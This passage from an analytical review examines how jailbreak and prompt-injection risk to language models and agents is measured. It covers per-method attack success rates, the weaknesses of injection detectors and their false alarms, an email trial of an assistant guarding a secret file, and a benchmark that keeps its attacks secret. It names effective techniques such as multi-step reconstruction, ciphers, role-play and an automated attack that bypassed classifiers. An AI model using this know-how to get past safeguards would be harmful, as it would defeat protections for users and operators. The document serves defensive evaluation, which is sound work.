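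Jones and colleagues used 900 questions to forecast the risk among 90,000, and 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is a wide margin, but a developer can at least use the method to anticipate a failure that never occurred in testing. It assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as the test questions and that attackers do not adapt.

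Forecasts of this kind can also fail on prompts from real users. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested one on toxic prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. The paper measured the probability that a model's reply would start with an offensive word, and the forecast underestimated the highest probability for all eleven models.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) addresses the narrower problem of how often a model gives a harmful answer to one question. If the true rate is 1 in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no harmful ones. The proposed method instead samples from an altered version of the model that gives harmful answers more often, then corrects for the alteration, so a tester can estimate a rate of about 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. It could help developers find a model's weaknesses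 on questions they already have, but it doesn't identify strategies they haven't thought of.

### A low average with one serious weakness

A model can resist most strategies and still be very vulnerable to one. *Jailbreak Foundry* (Fang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 30 published jailbreak methods on ten models, using the same harmful requests and automated judge throughout.

GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had the lowest average attack success rate, at 9.13%. Fifteen of the 30 methods never worked on it. But one method, which disguises a request and has the model reconstruct it in several steps, succeeded 82% of the time. Another, which presents the request as part of a report, succeeded 51.1% of the time.

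If attackers used all 30 methods equally often, these two would account for almost half of all successes. Fixing the weaknesses that the other 28 exploit would roughly halve the average success rate, but anyone who knew the best method would still succeed 82% of the time. The average is useful for predicting the results of attackers who choose methods at random, but attackers are likely to prefer methods that work.

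Other models had different weaknesses. Attacks on GPT-5.1 succeeded 29.5% of the time on average, but success rates for individual methods ranged from 0% to 94%. The method that reached 94% worked every time on Qwen3-14B but never on GPT-OSS-120B. Developers therefore need to test their own models against many strategies.

Fang and colleagues also built a system of AI agents that turned research papers into working attack code in 28 minutes on average. For eight of the 30 methods, the system had no published code to start from. A method may therefore be rare today only because few people have taken the time to implement it, and it could quickly become easy to reuse.

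### Weighing frequency against harm

The expected harm from strategy i is

Hᵢ = Nᵢ × rᵢ × hᵢ

where Nᵢ is the number of attempts, rᵢ is the share that succeed and hᵢ is the average harm from each success. Suppose attackers try a common strategy 10,000 times and succeed 1% of the time, causing $100 of damage each time. The expected harm is $10,000. If they try a rare strategy only ten times but succeed half the time, causing $100,000 of damage each time, the expected harm is $500,000. In this example, the rare strategy does 50 times as much harm despite making up about 0.1% of attempts.

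A rare strategy may also be weak or aimed at worthless targets. Defenders can reasonably prioritize strategies by frequency when a successful attack does about the same damage whichever strategy the attacker uses. But frequency is a poor guide when a few targets are worth far more than the others, because attackers have good reason to save unusual methods for those targets.

A rare strategy can also do a lot of harm if it is easy to reuse. The fake control panel from the Gray Swan competition accounted for few of the successful attacks but worked in about half of the scenarios. If its author had shared it, many other people could have used it with little extra work.

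Attempts to run commands or extract hidden information make up at most 1.1% of the web injections that Khodayari and colleagues found. If these attempts succeeded as often as the rest but each success did 100 times as much damage, they could account for about half of the total harm.

Nobody has measured the true ratio, but it probably depends heavily on the agent. Khodayari and colleagues found that these two types of attack were mainly aimed at customer-support agents, which may have access to user data, internal systems or transactions. They warn that even uncommon injections could have serious consequences in such agents. The same injection would usually do little damage in a program that only summarises public web pages.

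Restricting an agent's tools and data, as Meta's Rule of Two does, can therefore reduce the danger even from strategies that nobody has seen yet, because it can lower hᵢ for them. Training and detectors mainly lower rᵢ for strategies similar to those the developer already knows.

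## How test sets differ from deployed systems

The fifth premise is that the attacks researchers have measured resemble those that deployed systems face. Most of the figures so far come from benchmarks, competitions and paid testing, which can understate or overstate the risk in real use.

### Detectors that recognise the dataset

Benchmarks for detectors usually combine several datasets of attacks and harmless text. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) examined whether detectors trained on such a mixture learn to recognise attacks or only the datasets the attacks come from. The mixture contained 105,000 texts from 18 datasets, and 47% of the texts were malicious. Fomin trained a simple classifier to distinguish malicious texts from harmless ones, using the internal activity of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed them.

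The main measure was AUC, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen attack a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless text. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. In ordinary cross-validation, a tester shuffles all the texts, splits them into five parts, and tests each part with a detector trained on the other four. Fomin's detector scored 0.996 this way. But each part contains text from every dataset, so the detector had always trained on text from the same datasets it was tested on.

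Leave-one-dataset-out evaluation removes this advantage:

1. Set aside one whole dataset.
2. Train the detector on all the others.
3. Test it on the dataset it has never seen.
4. Repeat for every dataset and combine the results.

The AUC fell to 0.912, which means the chance of ranking an attack below a harmless text rose 22-fold, from 0.4% to 8.8%. Across four language models, the drop in AUC ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points. Some of the drop may come from combining scores from separately trained detectors, which may not use the same scale. But accuracy on individual datasets fell too, as the table shows for the six that come with their own test sets.

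| Dataset | Share malicious | Accuracy when training included the dataset | Accuracy when it did not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |

Enron is a collection of ordinary office emails. A detector trained on some of them flagged 0.8% of the others as attacks, while one trained on none of them flagged 17.4%. A company that installed the second detector on its email would get far more false alarms than cross-validation predicted.

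### How a detector learns the wrong thing

Eleven of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so a detector can classify their texts correctly just by identifying which dataset they come from. If every office email in the training data is harmless, a detector may learn to treat anything that looks like an office email as safe, and then miss an injection hidden in one.

Fomin found that the datasets are easy to tell apart. A classifier trained to name the source of a text was right 96.6% of the time. To find features that depend on particular datasets, Fomin compared the weight wⱼ that the detector gives feature j with its weight wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ after training without dataset i. The feature's retention is

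rⱼ = the minimum of wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ over all datasets i

A retention near 1 means the feature stays useful whichever dataset is missing. A low or negative retention means the feature is a shortcut, because its usefulness depends on one dataset. Of the 50 most heavily weighted features, 14 had a retention below 0.5. That cutoff is arbitrary, and other reasonable cutoffs give between 7 and 28 shortcuts.

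These shortcuts may not be the main cause of the gap. Removing the 14 features barely changed the AUC, apparently because other features carried the same information. There was also a 12.5-point gap on datasets that each contain both attacks and harmless text, where identifying the dataset does not reveal the answer. Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points. One remedy, removing the directions in the model's activity that best identify the datasets, raised detection by 21.4 points on one collection of injections but lowered it by 34.4 on another. This suggests that the detector uses some of the same information to recognise datasets and attacks.

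Holding out a dataset from training is a more realistic test, but it does not measure protection against new strategies, because the held-out dataset may contain familiar strategies in a different format. Fomin notes that even this test will understate the gap in real use if the datasets were built in similar ways.

Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, found a more extreme failure in detectors that read the record of an agent's actions. They trained several on AgentDrift, a set of computer-generated agent sessions, and tested them on recorded sessions from AgentDojo, where the AUC was between 0.47 and 0.52, no better than guessing. One of these designs reached 0.996 when trained and tested on AgentDojo.

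The AlignmentCheck monitor transferred much better, with an AUC of 0.930 on AgentDojo. It uses a language model to check whether each action serves a goal the user did not set, and it was not trained on either benchmark. This fits the earlier evidence that defences generalise better when they compare the agent's actions with the user's request than when they learn what past attacks look like.

### False alarms on unfamiliar text

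A detector can also fail in deployment by blocking harmless text. In *PIDS-Bench*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested seven detectors on several kinds of unfamiliar input. On text like its training data, the best detector they trained had an F1 score above 0.98 and blocked only 1.2% of harmless prompts. F1 combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that are real, and its maximum is 1.

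It also blocked 31% of 872 harmless prompts, taken from public collections, that mention subjects such as security or system prompts. Many of these mistakes had high confidence scores, so changing the threshold did not solve the problem. Shire and Kim could not get the false-alarm rate on these prompts below about 23% while keeping F1 at 0.95 or higher.

Adding harmless prompts that resemble attacks to the training data almost eliminated false alarms on the researchers' own test prompts, which were written in a similar style, but most false alarms on the public prompts remained. A developer who tested only on the researchers' prompts would think the problem was solved.

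The failures also depended on subject and format. One detector caught only 43.5% of attacks phrased in programming terms, though it caught nearly all of those about medicine, law and finance. A simpler detector based on word frequencies caught 91.6% of the programming attacks but flagged 25% of harmless legal texts. When Shire and Kim put harmless prompts inside a data format, surrounded them with other text or gave them an official-looking opening, their best detector flagged 81% of them. The prompts were difficult even before these changes, so the figure doesn't estimate the rate of false alarms in ordinary use, but agents often receive text in such formats.

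Biswas (2026), in *Confidently Wrong*, studied how detectors perform when a developer sets the threshold on one kind of text and keeps it for others. Biswas set each threshold so that the detector flagged 1% of harmless standalone prompts, then used the same threshold on jailbreaks and on documents with and without injections. The table shows results for three released detectors and a general language model asked to judge whether the text contained an injection. The injections in documents were instructions to change the form of the model's answer, for example by translating it.

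| Detector | Standalone injections missed | Injections in documents missed | Jailbreaks missed | Harmless documents flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtectAI v2 | 54.8% | 69.3% | 13.6% | 39.7% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, larger | 53.2% | 69.3% | 1.0% | 14.5% |
| Prompt-Guard-2, smaller | 83.7% | 96.7% | 8.3% | 2.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B as judge | 31.2% | 80.5% | 8.1% | 0.1% |

The judge missed most of the injections in documents even though its AUC on them was 0.909. It usually scored attacks higher than harmless documents, but nearly all the scores were below the threshold. A good AUC therefore doesn't guarantee that a detector will work at the threshold its developer chose.

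Biswas emphasises that the detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly harmless. This is largely because the three released detectors had thresholds between 0.004 and 0.028, and any attack they missed must have scored below the threshold. Biswas also tried the injections on two small models, and the missed ones worked about as often as the caught ones. This result is more informative because it shows that the detectors were not missing only weak attacks.

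### What attackers know and how often they can try

Many tests use only static attacks. Abbasi and colleagues audited eleven evaluations of agent detectors and found that only one included adaptive attackers. Static tests understate the risk from someone who can see what gets blocked and try again. A chatbot user can usually do this, at least until the provider closes the account.

Other tests give attackers more queries or more information than they would normally have. Nasr and colleagues allowed up to 800 queries per task, and participants in the Gray Swan competition could watch the agent's conversation. Someone who emails an injection to a stranger may never learn what the stranger's agent did with it, so these tests probably overstate how often a first attempt against that person would succeed.

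An attacker who can make only a few attempts on the target may be able to practise on another copy of the same agent. Many agents are commercial products, so an attacker can subscribe to the one the victim uses, try hundreds of injections and send the victim only the best. The practice copy will lack the victim's own instructions, data and connected tools, so an attack that works on it may fail on the victim's agent. The number of attempts an attacker can make on the target therefore matters less for a widely sold agent in its standard form than for one a company has heavily customised.

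### Tools and permissions

Abbasi and colleagues define tool coverage as the share of tool calls in a test that use a tool the detector saw in training. They hid some tool names to test detectors at lower coverage. Near 50% coverage, the detectors that had performed better began to perform worse than the others. These detectors relied on tool names and had not been trained to handle unknown ones. Hiding some names during training largely fixed this.

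Low coverage is likely in practice because companies connect agents to their own systems. Only 7 of AgentDojo's 67 tools also appear in AgentDrift, even though both are research benchmarks. A developer who chooses a detector by its score on familiar tools could therefore choose the wrong one.

A test also sets what the agent is allowed to do. If the test agent can send money immediately but the deployed agent needs the user's approval, the test overstates the danger. If the deployed agent can reach more sensitive data than the test agent, the same attack success rate could lead to much more harm.

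### Defences around the model

Researchers often test a model without the safeguards it would have in a product. For example, the Gray Swan competition ran without detectors, and UK AISI developed its automated attack on Anthropic's classifiers without risking account bans. Such results can overstate what an outsider could do against the full product.

Account monitoring can make a weak detector more useful. Suppose a detector catches 95% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless requests. A harmless user who sends 100 requests will trigger one alarm on average, while someone who sends 100 attacks will trigger about 95. The provider can respond to the pattern even though a single alarm means little. But Shire and Kim's results suggest that a security researcher with no bad intentions could also trigger many alarms. Monitoring accounts also works less well against prompt injections, because a malicious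 email is processed through the victim's account.

### When almost every alarm is false

In the eleven evaluations that Abbasi and colleagues audited, attacks or other anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples wherever the test set mixed both kinds. They are probably much rarer in most real traffic. This matters because the share of alarms that are real, called precision, depends on how common attacks are:

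precision = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F)

Here π is the share of inputs that are attacks, T is the share of attacks the detector catches, and F is the share of harmless inputs it flags. The table applies this to a million inputs, with T at 95% and F at 1%.

| Share of inputs that are attacks | True alarms | False alarms | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 475,000 | 5,000 | 99% |
| 1 in 50 | 19,000 | 9,800 | 66% |
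| 1 in 1,000 | 950 | 9,990 | 8.7% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |

In every row, the detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless inputs. If one input in 10,000 is an attack, the million inputs include 100 attacks, and the detector catches 95 of them. But it also flags 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless inputs, or about 105 false alarms for every attack it catches. To make half of the alarms real, the developer would have to cut the false-alarm rate to about one in 10,500 harmless inputs without missing more attacks.

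AUC does not reveal this problem because it does not depend on how common attacks are. One of the detectors that Abbasi and colleagues trained had a respectable AUC of 0.879 on sessions from the same benchmark. If 2% of sessions contained attacks, only 7.6% of its alarms would be real, compared with about 80% if half of the sessions did. AlignmentCheck transferred well between benchmarks, but with an open model and its standard alarm rule, only 9.6% of its alarms would be real at a 2% attack rate.

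Attacks could be even rarer for an agent that browses the web. Khodayari and colleagues found injections on about eight in every million pages. On a million pages, a detector that flagged 1% of harmless pages would raise about 10,000 false alarms and at most eight real ones. Their search missed some injections, and agents do not visit pages at random, but agents would have to encounter injections at more than a thousand times this rate for most alarms to be real.

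How much these false alarms matter depends on what the system does with a flagged input. If it only sends the input to a second, more resource-intensive check, a 1% false alarm rate may be acceptable. If both checks had the same error rates as the detector in the table and made their mistakes independently, about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones would remain per million inputs at an attack rate of one in 10,000. In practice, both checks are likely to make mistakes on the same unusual texts. If every alarm stops the agent, however, 1% is far too high. An agent that reads 50 harmless items during a task would have about a 39% chance of stopping because of a false alarm.

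Developers often have to choose a stricter threshold than a balanced test set would suggest, and so catch fewer attacks. A published detection rate is of little use without the false-alarm rate at the same threshold.

### An assistant that withstood 6,000 emails

*What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* (Irarrázaval, 2026) describes a 2026 public trial that came closer to real use than most tests. Irarrázaval invited anyone to email an AI assistant named Fiu and try to make it reveal the contents of a secret file. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had a few lines of instructions against prompt injection. Over 2,000 people sent more than 6,000 emails, trying methods such as impersonating administrators, inventing emergencies and writing in other languages, but none of them got the assistant to reveal the secret.

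If every email had the same independent chance of success, zero successes in 6,000 attempts would make a success rate above about 0.05% unlikely. In the Gray Swan competition, attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 0.5% of the time, a rate that would have produced about 30 leaks from 6,000 emails. The model, the goal and the participants all differed, so the gap could have several causes. One is probably that competitors could see what the agent was doing.

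The trial has limits that make the assistant look safer than it may be:

- Irarrázaval had told it not to reply, because replies cost too much, so most attackers got no feedback. He thinks that 20 emails in a conversation would be more dangerous than 20 separate attempts.
- After about 500 emails, the assistant noted in its memory that this was probably "a coordinated security exercise". An assistant with a normal inbox would have no such warning.
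- At first it processed emails in batches, and obvious attacks made it suspicious of the emails that followed. Irarrázaval later gave each email a fresh context.
- Its instructions named the very file that attackers wanted. Most users would not list every secret in advance.
- The trial covered one model and one kind of harm, and some of the emails were just congratulations.

The prize was also small. It started at $100, according to *Someone's Trying to Jailbreak My Cousins (And I'm Here For It)*, a blog post from the trial's early days, though sponsors later increased it. An attacker with a more valuable target would have reason to try harder.

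Even at a success rate of 0.05%, an attacker who targeted a million similar assistants would succeed against about 500. Willison (2026) sees the result as a sign that developers' training is making injections much harder, but still advises against deploying a system where an injection could cause irreversible damage. The trial supports the narrower conclusion that a strong model with simple instructions can resist many casual attackers who get almost no feedback.

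The trial also showed that surrounding systems can interfere with an attack. Google suspended the assistant's email account for three days after the large number of messages and automated requests set off its fraud detection. The suspension would have slowed an attacker who relied on volume, but it also left the assistant's owner without the account.

### Attacks from papers and attacks from testers

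The source of a test's attacks also affects its results. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks at Anthropic for *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. Fifteen came from the company's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for successful attacks, and five from expert testing organisations. The other eight were already public, mostly from academic papers.

The testers' attacks tend to be more elaborate than the public ones. By the labels in the researchers' catalogue, 14 of the testers' 20 attacks combine at least two mechanisms, such as a cipher and a role for the model to play, compared with three of the eight public attacks. Testers had to get past working safeguards, so a simple published method was often not enough.

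Bug bounty collections are also biased, however, because testers design their attacks for the system they are paid to break. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks use ciphers, which help hide a request from a detector, so a developer whose product has no detector might learn little from such a collection. In the Italian classroom experiment, where students attacked a small model directly, only about 10% of conversations used encoding or obfuscation.

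Expert attacks also go out of date. Zhu and colleagues tried the 28 jailbreaks with 25 harmful biology requests on three Claude models protected by Anthropic's current classifiers. Most of the jailbreaks almost never got past the classifiers. The main exception was Boundary Point Jailbreaking, UK AISI's automated attack, which got past them 92–100% of the time. This attack is one of the public ones in the collection, so an attack's source doesn't reliably predict its strength. It seems to matter more whether anyone has developed the attack against the current defence.

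Counting every bypass as a success can overstate the danger, since some jailbreaks make the model less useful. Zhu and colleagues measured this with harmless biology questions. On average across the jailbreaks, Claude Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its normal performance, but Claude Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost only 7.7%. With Boundary Point Jailbreaking, Opus lost about 2%. Stronger models could also read ciphers that weaker ones could not. A cipher that fails because a weak model can't read it may work well on that model's successor, so an old test result can become too optimistic even if the attack stays the same.

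### A benchmark with undisclosed attacks

In October 2026, MLCommons, a consortium that publishes AI benchmarks, released a jailbreak test and kept its attacks secret to make it harder for developers to train on them. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) describes choosing the attacks from a taxonomy that sorts jailbreaks by how they work. The taxonomy has four families, divided into eight categories and then 17 mechanisms. Each attack is classified only under the mechanism it mainly relies on, and the benchmark includes at least one attack from every category.

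This prevents a test set from consisting mostly of variants of one popular method, and lets readers see which kinds of attack the set covers. The researchers withhold the specific attacks, altered prompts and code, partly to avoid helping attackers, but authorised reviewers can inspect them.

The benchmark starts with 264 hazardous requests, 24 for each of 11 subjects, and tests each one in plain form and after applying jailbreaks. The jailbreaks raised the average share of unsafe responses across eight open-weight models from 11.08% to 18.65%. Attacks based on role-play and templates produced the highest rate, 35.7%, while the four categories that relied on encoding, direct commands or small changes to the text produced rates between 12.0% and 14.9%.

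Secrecy only partly prevents developers from preparing for the test. The original requests come from a public set of about 12,000, so a developer could train a model to refuse them. Developers can also train models to reject anything that looks like a jailbreak, which might explain why three of the larger models gave fewer unsafe responses to the jailbreaks than to the plain requests. The benchmark has no harmless requests in the same formats, so it can't show whether these models would refuse those too.

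The automated judge is another source of uncertainty. On a set of human-labelled responses, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. A judge with those error rates would flag at least 37.9% of responses as unsafe on average, even if every response were safe. The benchmark's overall rate was half that, so the judge must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of safe responses in the main test, perhaps because more of the responses were clear refusals. Readers therefore can't use the published error rates to correct the results. Maple and colleagues warn against treating the unsafe-response rates as precise.

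The attacks are also static and limited to a single message, with settings the researchers chose by testing on three older models. They took all the attacks from published research, practitioners' reports and community submissions, and in some cases could not reproduce the original papers' success rates. A taxonomy can ensure that a test covers the known mechanisms more evenly, but it can't add attacks that nobody has reported. It also doesn't show how often people use each mechanism against deployed systems, so the benchmark's average doesn't estimate how often real attacks succeed.
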